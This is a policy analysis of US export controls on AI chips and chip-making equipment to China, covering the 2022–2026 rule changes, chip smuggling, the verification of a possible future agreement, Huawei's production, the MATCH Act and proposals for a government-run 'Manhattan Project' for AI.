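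The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced the first broad controls on 7 October 2022. A chip needed a licence if it exceeded limits on both its processing power and the speed of its connections to other chips. Nvidia, which designs most of the world's AI chips, stayed within the limits by selling China the A800 and H800, which had slower connections but about the same processing power as the A100 and H100 it sold elsewhere.

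A year later BIS dropped the connection speed test, which brought both Chinese versions under the controls. Nvidia then designed the H20, which has only about 15% of the H100's processing power but has fast memory that makes it good at running trained models.

| Date | What the US changed | Best Nvidia AI chip China could legally buy |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Limits on processing power combined with connection speed | A800, later H800 |
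| October 2023 | Limits on processing power alone | H20 |
| April 2025 | Licence requirement for the H20 | In effect, none |
| August 2025 | H20 licences, in return for 15% of the revenue | H20 |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case review of the H200 | H200 |
| November 2026 | Limits on renting chips abroad, licences for five more countries | H200, though Nvidia has stopped shipping it |

The Biden administration also wrote the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have sorted the world's countries into tiers with different access to chips. The Trump administration never enforced it and formally withdrew it in November 2026.

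Export controls that are repeatedly loosened and tightened may backfire more easily than steady ones. Chinese companies can stockpile chips whenever the rules loosen, and Beijing still has reason to build its own chip industry because the supply could stop again.

### The H200 episode

In December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. The H200 is older than Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which remain off limits, but it has more than six times the H20's processing power. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) refused such sales by default until 15 January 2026, when it began considering each application on its merits.

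Financial Express (2026) lists the conditions on chip exports to China and Macau. Shipments could not exceed 50% of the quantity Nvidia shipped to American customers, or use production capacity those customers needed. Chinese buyers had to follow compliance procedures. The chips had to pass through the United States for independent testing, and importers paid a 25% tariff when the chips arrived there. If BIS applies the 50% cap to each product separately, the permitted quantity will shrink as American customers move to newer chips.

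The US government approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. The Chinese government then restricted imports because it wanted Chinese companies to use domestic processors. Several large internet companies each obtained about 10,000 H200s, but Reuters reported that around 600,000 were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping licensed chips of this generation to China. It has not explained why or said whether the halt is permanent.

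If the Hong Kong figure of 600,000 is right, the waiting chips would fill nearly 300 clusters the size of the one DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. But that many chips would cost $15 billion at an assumed $25,000 each, and Nvidia reported only $2.4 billion of such sales to China in the quarter to 25 October. Nvidia may have sold many of them in earlier quarters, or the count may be too high, which would fit Bessent's remark that China has ordered few.

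Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had lobbied for the sales, arguing that keeping American chipmakers out of China helps their Chinese competitors. Beijing's refusal weakens his argument, because it favoured domestic chips even when it was offered American ones. The refusal also fits badly with the idea that the Chinese government is racing to reach superintelligence first. A government that expected to win or lose everything within two years would probably have let the chips in, though Beijing may have been holding out for better ones.

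### The rule on rented chips

A Chinese company can use AI chips without importing them by renting computing power from a data centre in Malaysia. BIS used to advise that its rules didn't cover renting out computing power, because the customer receives no goods, software or technology (WilmerHale, *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). Singh, in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, cites an IFP estimate that such rentals could provide a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027.

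The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to stop this. In its announcement, BIS (2026) describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale reads that phrase as a sign that the government was split over whether to issue the rule.

Under the rule, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the centre will provide a large amount of computing power to a Chinese company. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives the limit as 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is the number of trillions of operations it can perform per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800. The limit therefore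 equals about 750 H100s or H200s, which matches the figure in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). By the same arithmetic, it equals about 330 Blackwell B200s.

Data centres that share workloads count as one data centre. The limit also covers foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies and anyone who trains models on their behalf. If a data centre's operator will not provide information about its customers, BIS presumes the supplier knows of a forbidden use, as Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains. Operators that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

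All shipments of these chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil now need a licence, because BIS considers the risk of diversion there unusually high. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes an exemption for companies headquartered in the US, and stricter checks on factories that make advanced chips for other firms. South Korean and Taiwanese chipmakers have already suspended some deliveries to China, according to BOL News' *China extends key mineral export relief in U.S. trade dispute*.

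The rule may not last in this form. BIS had backed a bill in Congress to give it power over remote access, which suggests it doubted whether existing law gave it enough authority, and a court might rule that it did not. The public can comment until 19 January 2027, nine days after the US-China trade truce expires, so the US could also offer to change or drop the rule in trade talks with China.

### How much of a lead the controls buy

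Fewer chips should mean smaller training runs and, once AI does much of the research, fewer AI systems to do it. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025), the best-known public count of AI computing clusters, placed about 75% of the clusters' combined performance in the United States and 15% in China in spring 2025. The count covered perhaps 10–20% of the world total, and Chinese owners have good reason not to disclose clusters of banned chips. The fivefold gap is therefore a rough estimate, and it is no longer recent.

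The gap in model quality looks smaller. IFP estimates it at about eight months, and Trump at a year or more. Chinese developers have also made a lot of progress with modest resources. China's Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, and Singh writes that observers saw it as a major step towards closing the gap with OpenAI and Anthropic, at much lower prices. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* estimates that K3's final training run used 2,000–3,000 Blackwell chips for two to three months. By comparison, Elon Musk's xAI already had about 200,000 Nvidia chips at a single site in Memphis by early 2025.

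A large gap in chips can translate into a lead of only a few months. Suppose that each year leading developers use four times as much compute, and better methods make each unit of compute three times as useful. Effective compute then grows twelvefold a year. A developer with a fifth of the leader's compute trails by log 5 ÷ log 12 ≈ 0.65 years, or about eight months. This matches IFP's estimate, though partly by luck. By the same calculation, a tighter rule that halved China's compute would add a little over three months to the lead.

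A three-month lead could matter a great deal if it came just before the most dangerous systems arrived and the leading developer used it for safety work. The calculation does not account for what a follower learns from the leader's published research or its models' answers, both of which shorten the lead.

### Smuggled chips and a later agreement

Smuggling reduces the benefit of the controls and, as Marsh warned, would make an agreement to slow AI development harder to verify. Smugglers try not to leave records like those Nvidia has of the chips it sells to named customers.

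Estimates of the number of smuggled chips vary widely. Grunewald and Fist, writing for the Center for a New American Security in 2025, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a best guess of 140,000. UA.News' *Study finds traces of Blackwell in Chinese AI models* gives a far higher figure, citing a TechCrunch report that the research group Epoch AI had counted around 2 million advanced chips reaching China in 2024–2025 through schemes that hid the final buyer. At $25,000 each, those chips would have cost $50 billion. That seems a lot to hide, and the figure comes through two news outlets, so it should be treated with caution.

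This uncertainty would make an agreement hard to check. If China had 3 million chips, the 1.5% that a cheating state might conceal under Plan A would be 45,000, far less than the margin of error in any estimate of smuggling. Inspectors could compare China's declaration with Nvidia's records and still not know whether it was complete.

They would have other clues, such as power use. With cooling, 45,000 H100s would draw about 60 megawatts, which is easy to notice at one site, but spread over 20 sites the same chips would look like ordinary data centres. Old chips also wear out or become too inefficient to matter, so chips smuggled today would do little harm to an agreement made in ten years and the most harm to one made soon. The controls presumably also reduce the total number of American chips in China, even though they cause some of the remaining chips to be hidden.

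Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, illustrates how little investigators can establish even about a prominent suspect in chip diversion. It began as the overseas arm of a Chinese video-game developer, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in 2025* (2026). Bloomberg found that Megaspeed and its affiliates imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2023 and November 2025, more than any other buyer in South-East Asia, according to HeadTopics' *Megaspeed Blacklisted by US for Nvidia Chip Diversion Suspicions*. That money would buy roughly 65,000 to 185,000 chips, depending on how much of it went on servers and other equipment.

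US authorities have been investigating since 2024 whether Megaspeed diverted chips to China. Singapore began its own inquiry in February 2025 and questioned the firm's then chief executive, but found insufficient evidence of a crime. Megaspeed says it obeys US export rules. Nvidia says its staff visited the company's data centres and found them legitimate, though it stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025.

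The Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six related companies to its trade blacklist, the Entity List, on 23 November 2026, after a scandal over Jensen Huang's relationship with a former Megaspeed executive. These were the first additions since October 2025, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). The listing cites a "significant risk" of diversion but does not state that any took place, according to Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026). After more than two years, the public still doesn't know how many of Megaspeed's chips went to China, if any did.

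### Traces of banned chips in published models

Some evidence of access to banned chips comes from the models themselves. On 12 November 2026 Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher who runs Unemployment Labs, published an analysis of models whose weights anyone can download. His method works as follows:

1. Before training, software fills a model with random-looking numbers, which it calculates from a starting value called a seed.
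2. The arrangement of those numbers depends on how many processor cores the chip has. Blackwell chips have 148 or 152, depending on the version, and Nvidia's older Hopper chips have fewer.
3. Training leaves some of the numbers almost unchanged.
4. By trying about 6 trillion combinations of seed and arrangement, an analyst can look for one that reproduces the surviving numbers.

Six models from DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group, all released since April 2026, matched Nvidia's Blackwell chips, while earlier models from the same companies matched its older Hopper chips. The matching method also correctly identified the hardware for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed it. Chance alone might produce a match about 8 standard deviations above random variation, but the strongest match for each of the six models was between 49 and 1,385 standard deviations above it.

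DePue also tested the result on real chips. A Blackwell B300 reproduced 461 of 469 rows of numbers from one DeepSeek model, and an H100 could not, according to Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI* (2026), a Vietnamese report on the study. The report adds that no outside group has fully repeated the tests on physical chips and that the public code includes data for only five sets of weights.

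The traces identify the chip that produced a model's starting numbers. DePue infers that the same kind of chip did the training, which is likely but not certain. The traces don't show where the chip was, and all six models came out before the November rule, so the companies could have rented Blackwells abroad without smuggling anything. The study is strong evidence that Chinese developers had access to the chips, but it provides little evidence of how they got it.

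It also gives inspectors a modest new tool, but a developer that knew about the method could easily defeat it by generating the starting numbers on an older chip or keeping its weights private.

### What happens if renting stops

For anyone hoping to verify an agreement, it matters which route Chinese developers use to get computing power.

| Source of computing power | Who has records | Can Washington cut it off? |
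|---|---|---|
| Licensed American chips in China | Nvidia and approved buyers | Only future deliveries |
| American chips rented abroad | Data-centre operators and, increasingly, host governments | Yes, through the operator |
| Smuggled chips in China | Mainly smugglers and users | Only by finding the smugglers |
| Chinese-made chips | Chinese makers and buyers | Not directly |

Chips that Chinese companies rent abroad are the easiest for outsiders to track. Their number is reflected in trade figures. Epoch AI, for example, estimates that Malaysia imported roughly 275,000 Nvidia AI chips in 2024–2025. Malaysia's trade minister has said that data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use. In a crisis, the US government could press an operator in Johor, Malaysia, to cut off a Chinese customer, which it could not do with a data centre in Inner Mongolia.

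The November rule could therefore reduce China's compute and make the rest harder to track. Suppose Chinese developers rent 400,000 chips abroad and lose access to all of them, and smugglers then replace one in ten. China would have access to 360,000 fewer chips, but 40,000 more that nobody can count. Someone who expects a race should welcome that result, but someone who expects a deal in the next few years might prefer to leave the chips in Malaysia and demand better records.

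The rule still allows small customers to rent chips. A Chinese company could rent 700 H100s at each of several unconnected sites, as long as the sites shared no workloads. This would help little with a large training run. By Unemployment Labs' best estimates, even the smallest of the Blackwell runs, for MiniMax-M3, needed 500–600 chips, well above the limit of about 330 B200s.

### Doing more with fewer chips

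DeepSeek is the standard example of scarcity making a developer more inventive. It trained V3, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s, the chips that Nvidia had slowed down to satisfy the 2022 rule. According to DeepSeek's technical report, its engineers coped by setting aside 20 of each chip's 132 processor cores to manage data traffic, doing much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, and designing the model to use only 37 billion of its 671 billion weights for each piece of text.

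If scarcity speeds up such improvements enough, they can make up for the shortage. Suppose controls leave Chinese developers with 40% of the chips they would otherwise have, but raise their yearly efficiency gain from threefold to fourfold. After one year they have 53% of the effective compute they would have had without controls. After three years they have 95%, and soon after that they have more than they would have had without controls. These figures are invented, and nobody has measured how much of DeepSeek's efficiency gains came from the controls. Some may have come from the desire to save money, which developers everywhere share, since 8-bit arithmetic cuts costs whether or not chips are scarce.

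Chinese developers still behave as if they need advanced chips, even with clever methods. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax all moved to Blackwell in 2026, about a year and a half after Nvidia began shipping it. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that the ban on advanced chips was the company's problem, and that money never had been.

DeepSeek also published its methods, so American companies could apply them to far larger clusters. That preserves the American lead but may make the world more dangerous, because everyone can build AI of a given ability sooner and with fewer chips, in data centres that inspectors are less likely to find. This seems the most serious version of the efficiency worry, and it applies even if the controls never help China to catch up.

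### How Beijing reads the controls

BIS justified the 2022 rule mainly by warning that China could use the chips to modernise its armed forces. But three weeks earlier Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had said that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in key technologies, including computing. A Chinese official who read both statements could reasonably conclude that the aim was to hold back China as a whole.

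A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman called the November rule "a typical act of economic coercion", according to Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*. Chen Hong, an academic, told the same state newspaper that the rule was rushed because of domestic pressure and power struggles between departments. If Chinese leaders agree with him, they may see the rule as the work of a faction that Trump could overrule.

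Their actions since then fit that reading. Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures on 17 November if Washington went ahead. The next day Xi welcomed Trump warmly in Shenzhen, and the Chinese account of their talks promised more cooperation on AI. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, says in NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* that Beijing's best option is to work through Trump to stop a spiral of further controls.

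China could retaliate with damaging export restrictions of its own. In December 2024 it responded to wider US chip controls by banning exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers use in chips and military equipment. China produces 99% of the world's primary gallium, according to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). In 2025 it also restricted rare earths during the tariff dispute, which helped make Washington back down.

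China suspended the minerals ban in November 2025. On 24 November 2026, a week after threatening to retaliate against the new chip rule, it extended the suspension until 27 January 2027. General licensing requirements and a ban on sales to American military users remain, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). By late November, China had announced no new countermeasures.

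So far, the controls have provoked trade retaliation and strengthened China's wish for self-reliance, without stopping talks about AI. They may still have made a race more likely by convincing Chinese leaders that the United States regards AI as decisive. But China set out to make its own chips long before 2022, and its refusal of the H200 suggests that it now values independence more than speed.

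### The case for tighter controls and the case against

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued for tighter controls in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026. He thinks democracies should not sell the Chinese government advanced chips, chip-making tools or data centres, and he likened such sales to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. He wrote that China is several years behind in making advanced chips in large numbers, and that very powerful AI will probably arrive before it catches up. He argued that denying China chips would give democracies extra time, which they could use to build AI more carefully.

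Amodei had already answered the efficiency argument a year earlier, in an essay about DeepSeek. He argued that when each chip accomplishes more, companies train more capable models rather than buy fewer chips, and the developer with the most chips still comes out ahead. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to train on Claude's answers, and added that a rival's chip supply also limits how much it can learn from American models.

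Anthropic has a commercial interest in holding back cheap Chinese competitors, and Nvidia has one in selling chips to them. These interests don't settle whether export controls are a good policy, but they are a reason to treat both companies' predictions about China with some suspicion.

Alvin Wang Graylin and Paul Triolo argued against US export controls on AI chips in *There Can Be No Winners in a US-China AI Arms Race*, published in MIT Technology Review in January 2025. They argued that American leaders had convinced themselves they were in a contest with China, and that advanced chips would not decide it. They also argued that the controls pushed China to invest in its own technology and made it harder for the two countries to cooperate on shared dangers.

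The two sides differ partly over how much chips matter. The evidence from 2026 favours Amodei on this, because Chinese developers went to considerable trouble and expense to get Blackwells. Graylin and Triolo have a stronger case on cooperation, since Amodei's buffer reduces the risk of an accident only if the Americans use that time to work on safety. If a president used all of it to go faster, the controls could work as intended without making American AI any safer.

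## Export controls on chip-making equipment

A ban on selling AI chips to China leaves Chinese chipmakers with a huge home market and little foreign competition. The profits help them build more factories, so the ban can help create an industry that eventually makes it ineffective. The United States and some of its allies therefore also restrict exports of the machines those factories need.

Marsh finds equipment controls more promising than chip controls because they slow Chinese chip factories, whereas a chip ban brings those factories customers. But equipment controls also create a protected market for Chinese equipment makers, because a factory that can't buy a Dutch or American machine has to try a Chinese one.

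Beijing can also protect its chipmakers from American competition by turning away imports, as it did with Nvidia's H200. If it keeps doing so, Chinese chipmakers will have customers whether or not Washington restricts chip exports, and they will be limited mainly by what their equipment can make.

### The machines and who sells them

A factory builds chips in layers on a disc of silicon called a wafer. For each layer, one machine deposits a thin film, a lithography machine projects a pattern onto a light-sensitive coating, and an etching machine removes the material that the pattern leaves uncovered. The factory repeats this dozens of times, while other machines check for defects.

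Lithography is the narrowest chokepoint, because only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines that print the finest patterns. In 2019 the Dutch government, under American pressure, stopped ASML's first sale of an EUV machine to China. Chinese chipmakers instead bought ASML's deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which were still legal to buy. According to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), they spent more than $13 billion on DUV machines between 2024 and early 2026, and probably have over 300 running.

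DUV machines can make advanced chips if engineers expose each wafer several times. This costs more and ruins more chips, but it is how Huawei gets its Ascend AI chips. The 2019 decision therefore led Chinese buyers to use older Dutch machines. A complete ban would have held China back more, but it would also have created more customers for Chinese lithography machines.

The United States restricted a much wider range of equipment in October 2022. It also barred Americans from supporting advanced Chinese chip factories, as the International Center for Law & Economics' *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors* explains. Japan and the Netherlands added their own licensing rules in 2023, but the three countries' rules don't fully match. Epoch AI lists the gaps for machines that stack chips on top of one another. Huawei hopes stacking will make up for the coarser patterns on its chips.

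| Task | Main suppliers | Controlled? |
|---|---|---|
| Etching holes through a chip for vertical wiring | Lam Research (US), Tokyo Electron (Japan) | Lam's machines, but not Tokyo Electron's |
| Lining and filling the holes with metal | Applied Materials and Lam Research (US), Tokyo Electron (Japan) | Yes |
| Grinding wafers thin | DISCO and Accretech (Japan) | Partly |
| Bonding wafers or chips together | EV Group (Austria), Besi (Netherlands), Applied Materials (US) | No |
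| Checking alignment and finding defects | KLA and Onto Innovation (US), Camtek (Israel) | No |

Chinese companies buy a lot of the equipment that the controls don't cover. Besi made 45% of its sales in China in the last three months of 2025, up from roughly 27% in the first six months. Epoch AI thinks the uncontrolled machines are enough for stacking two layers, but Huawei will find it much harder to stack more layers or to do it reliably.

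### What Chinese factories make in 2026

Huawei is the leading Chinese designer of AI chips, and SMIC is the main Chinese company that manufactures them. Epoch AI compares the two companies with Nvidia and its Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC. Its figures are median estimates, and it converts all chips into the number of Nvidia H100s with the same processing power.

| 2026 | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
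| AI chips produced | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Equivalent in H100s | 880,000 | 23 million |
| Transistors per square millimetre, latest process | 113 million | 224 million |

Huawei's output is less than 4% of Nvidia's on this measure, and about 6% at the top of Epoch AI's uncertainty range. The real gap is probably wider, because Huawei's software is less mature and its chips spend more time idle.

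The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* reached a similar figure earlier. To be safe, it assumed that Huawei would make 800,000 AI chips in 2025, double the highest public estimate at the time. Epoch AI now thinks Huawei made about that many. Analysts have therefore underestimated Chinese production before, and Huawei's share stayed so low only because Nvidia grew rapidly.

Huawei could not have made that many chips from Chinese parts alone. Investigators who took apart its best chip of 2025 found processors from TSMC and memory from South Korea. Huawei had bought about $500 million of TSMC wafers through a shell company and stockpiled memory before a ban took effect. Epoch AI expects about a third of the 2026 chips to contain stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory.

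Yield, the share of chips that work, is much less certain. 3DTested's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs* assumes a yield below 50% for SMIC. Yield depends heavily on chip size, because a larger chip is more likely to contain a defect. If 70% of phone chips measuring 137 square millimetres work, then at the same density of defects about 35% of chips measuring 400 square millimetres would work, and about 12% of those measuring 800. Huawei has shrunk each of the two processors in an Ascend from about 665 square millimetres to 400, probably for this reason.

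Production is also slow. JP Morgan estimates that a wafer takes about eight months to become a finished Ascend chip, against three months for a comparable TSMC process, according to The AI Track's *Huawei Could Take 60% of China’s AI Chip Market*.

Even so, SMIC could make far more processors than Huawei can use. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* projects that SMIC will be able to process 60,000 advanced wafers a month by the end of 2026, and that 20,000 of those would be enough to make millions of Ascend processors.

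### The shortage of memory

Huawei lacks high-bandwidth memory (HBM), memory chips stacked next to the processor to supply it with data quickly. The United States has barred foreign manufacturers from selling HBM to China since December 2024.

No Chinese company can yet make HBM in volume, according to Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026*. CXMT, the largest Chinese memory maker, reportedly gets yields of 20–30% on its most advanced HBM, compared with about 70% at South Korea's SK hynix. Much of this information comes from anonymous sources.

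Epoch AI is more optimistic about Chinese memory supply. It expects CXMT and a smaller company, XMC, to supply enough memory for about 240,000 Ascend chips in 2026, whereas Tom's Hardware found no confirmed production at XMC. Epoch AI also says Huawei is coping with the shortage by using slower memory in about half its 2026 chips, which are designed for work that needs less data. Tom's Hardware, however, lists the memory in those chips as HBM.

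The shortage should ease as CXMT expands. But Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei had to rely on Chinese HBM alone, its output would still be only about 1% of Nvidia's in 2028. On optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory production, Huawei could make the equivalent of 12–18 million H100s in 2030, or 12–18% of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028.

### A larger share of the home market

Huawei's position in China looks much stronger. Nvidia had about 90% of China's AI computing power before the controls, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. Huawei's Eric Xu now says Ascend chips outsell Nvidia's in China, though he admits Huawei can't make enough for its customers there (ServerNews' *Глава Huawei*). According to a projection in The AI Track, Huawei will have 60% of the market by the end of 2026. Huawei expects about $12 billion in AI chip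 revenue this year, up from $7.5 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*.

These figures show that Chinese chips are replacing American ones, but they do not show that China has enough chips. Huawei's share would rise even if its output stayed flat, as long as Nvidia's sales fell. TrendForce's *2026 China AI Chip Industry* finds that the gap between China's demand for computing power and its supply is still widening. Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

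Chinese companies therefore have the protected market that critics of chip controls warned about, but controls on equipment and memory have limited their ability to take advantage of it. So far, this supports Marsh's preference for equipment controls.

### Would China have built its own machines anyway?

If the controls persuaded China to develop equipment that it would otherwise have bought, they may do harm in the long run. If China was going to develop it anyway, the controls mostly cause delay.

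John Moolenaar, who chairs the House of Representatives' China committee and is a sponsor of the bill that would tighten the restrictions, takes the second view. He told a Dutch newspaper that Beijing would "inevitably" use ASML's machines to build its own industry and push ASML out. Roger Dassen, ASML's chief financial officer, argues that tighter restrictions would speed up Chinese development. His company would lose a great deal of money from them.

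China's spending gives some support to both. Its government set up a national chip investment fund of about 139 billion yuan in 2014, well before any of these controls, then a second of about 204 billion in 2019 and a third of 344 billion in 2024. The second fund was 47% larger than the first. The same percentage increase would have made the third about 300 billion yuan, so at most a modest part of it looks like a response to the equipment controls. This is a crude estimate from three funds, and the second may already have been a response to American pressure on Huawei and the telecoms company ZTE.

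Reuters reported in December 2025 that Beijing was also requiring chipmakers seeking approval for new capacity to show that at least half their equipment would be Chinese, with exceptions for advanced production lines. The rule leads factories to choose Chinese machines even when they could legally import better ones. Analysts told Reuters that China was about 50% self-sufficient in machines for cleaning wafers and stripping off the light-sensitive coating. It is much further behind in lithography.

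The 50% rule makes it harder to tell what effect the controls have had. The rule could be industrial policy that China would have adopted anyway, or protection against further American restrictions. Chinese officials themselves may not know how much each motive contributed.

Academic studies offer only indirect evidence. In a 2024 paper for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, Crosignani, Han and colleagues tracked American suppliers whose Chinese customers came under export controls. The suppliers became more likely to drop Chinese customers, including some that the controls did not cover. Their share prices fell by about 2.5% on average, a total loss of about $130 billion in market value. Lost American sales create an opening for Chinese competitors, but the study did not measure what Chinese companies did next.

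Pengfei Han, Wei Jiang and Danqing Mei used patents to measure how far American and Chinese technology had separated in each field. Greater separation was associated with more Chinese patents, but also with lower productivity and market value at Chinese firms. This fits the idea that isolation makes companies invent substitutes for things they could once buy more cheaply. But the finding is a correlation across many industries, mostly from before the 2022 equipment rules, and a patent count is weak evidence of whether a machine works.

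Claims about AI chips are even weaker. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) says that American controls correlate with faster Chinese chip production. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) argues that the chip controls were at least as likely to have spurred Chinese innovation as to have contained it. Neither estimates what China would have produced without the controls.

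The timing of CXMT's expansion doesn't by itself show that export controls caused it. The company's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was more than eight times what it had been a year earlier, and it is building several new factories. But memory has been scarce and expensive around the world, so CXMT would probably have had the money to expand even without the controls.

### How AI timelines change the answer

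The International Center for Law & Economics says the case for export controls depends mainly on whether transformative AI arrives within two or three years or takes a decade or more. On the longer timeline, China could become self-sufficient, and the controls would have sped that up while costing American companies sales.

As an invented example, suppose Chinese factories with unrestricted imports would make 10 units of AI computing power this year and increase that by 40% a year. Equipment controls would halve this year's output but would raise growth to 60% a year by encouraging domestic industry.

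| Years from now | Yearly output without controls | Yearly output with controls |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 2 | 20 | 13 |
| 5 | 54 | 52 |
| 10 | 289 | 550 |

China makes fewer chips under the controls than it would without them for about five years, and more after that. If growth under the controls were 50%, China would make fewer chips for about ten years. If growth were 40% with or without the controls, because China would have built its own machines just as quickly anyway, the controls would always halve Chinese output. Nobody can predict these growth rates to within ten percentage points a decade ahead.

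The controls could raise Chinese chip output only if Chinese machines more than replaced the lost imports. That would be hard, because without controls Chinese factories could use both foreign and domestic machines. A more likely harm is that China stops needing foreign equipment sooner. Washington would then lose the ability to slow Chinese AI in a crisis, and inspectors would find it harder to count China's chips under a later agreement.

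Chinese self-sufficiency in chips could also make a war over Taiwan more likely. The International Center for Law & Economics warns that if China no longer depended on Taiwanese chips but the United States still did, Chinese leaders might conclude that a war would hurt America more than China. Equipment controls could postpone or hasten that situation, depending on whether they delay China's chip factories or eventually speed up their development.

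China still looks several years away from self-sufficiency in advanced chips. Epoch AI doubts that Chinese EUV machines will be ready before 2030. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen had built a prototype that produced EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. The government wanted chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

However, Chinese companies sometimes beat their own schedules. Huawei has brought forward its next Ascend chip by three quarters, to early 2027, according to *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread* (Ma, 2026), an article in a Chinese state newspaper.

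If the most dangerous AI systems arrive around 2027, as Lifland and colleagues expect, the equipment controls already in force will probably have limited China more than they helped it. If those systems are more than ten years away, the net effect of the controls depends on how much of its equipment industry China would have built without them.

### The fight over servicing

A bill before Congress, the MATCH Act, would close many of the gaps between American and allied rules. It would give countries such as the Netherlands and Japan 150 days, extendable by up to 90, to match American restrictions. If talks failed and further delay would seriously harm national security, the Commerce Department would have to restrict certain foreign machines itself (Zhang, 2026, *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools*). The bill's supporters hope to pass it as part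 of the annual defence bill.

The MATCH Act would also restrict repairs, software updates and other support for machines already in Chinese factories. This could matter more than a ban on new sales. CXMT and the memory maker YMTC have stockpiled enough DUV machines for three years of expansion, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026), but yields at Chinese factories would start to fall within 12–18 months without ASML's maintenance. The existing American ban on supporting advanced Chinese factories covers American engineers but not ASML's Dutch ones.

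The Dutch government wants Congress to drop the bill. ASML made 29.1% of its sales in China in 2025 and expects about 20% in 2026. Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, the Dutch trade minister, told parliament that the bill could make it impossible for ASML to do any business in China, and that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" (Quell (2026), in *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*). His government would rather decide on licences case by case.

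Without allied support, the United States would have to claim authority over foreign machines on the grounds that they contain American technology. That might work at first, since ASML would struggle to replace its American parts quickly. But it would give every foreign supplier a reason to stop using American parts, and China might retaliate against Europe as well as the United States by restricting mineral exports. New Chinese decrees also threaten heavy penalties for foreign companies that break contracts to comply with other countries' sanctions, so ASML could be forced to break either American or Chinese law.

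Critics say a servicing ban might also push Chinese engineers to learn to manage without ASML. They could take apart the machines they already have, modify them and copy the parts. They probably do some of this already, but they have less reason to risk damaging a machine worth tens of millions of dollars while ASML will still repair it. A threat to withdraw servicing might therefore be more useful than a ban, because the United States could use it as leverage without forcing China to develop these skills.

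A servicing ban would also be slow to take effect. If the MATCH Act became law at the end of December 2026 and the allies refused to cooperate, the Commerce Department would probably act between late May and late August 2027. Chinese chip yields might not fall until between mid-2028 and early 2029. That would be too late to affect an intelligence explosion in 2027. If advanced AI did not arrive until the late 2030s, Chinese engineers would have had about ten years to learn to maintain the machines themselves.

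## A Manhattan Project for AI

A "Manhattan Project for AI" would put the US government in charge of some or all American work on AGI. People use the name for very different schemes, and most of the arguments about it apply to only some of these schemes.

### Four schemes under one name

| Version | What the government does | Who builds the most capable models |
|---|---|---|
| Public funding | Pays for research, data and computers | Competing companies, as now |
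| Pooled compute under contract | Signs contracts that bring chips and researchers together | One company or a joint venture |
| One government-run project | Directs the work and keeps others away from the frontier | The government |
| Nationalisation | Takes ownership of the companies | State-owned companies |

Public funding doesn't change the competition between American companies. Pooling their chips under contract or having the government run a project itself could end that competition. If the chips were pooled, a contractor's managers would still make the daily decisions.

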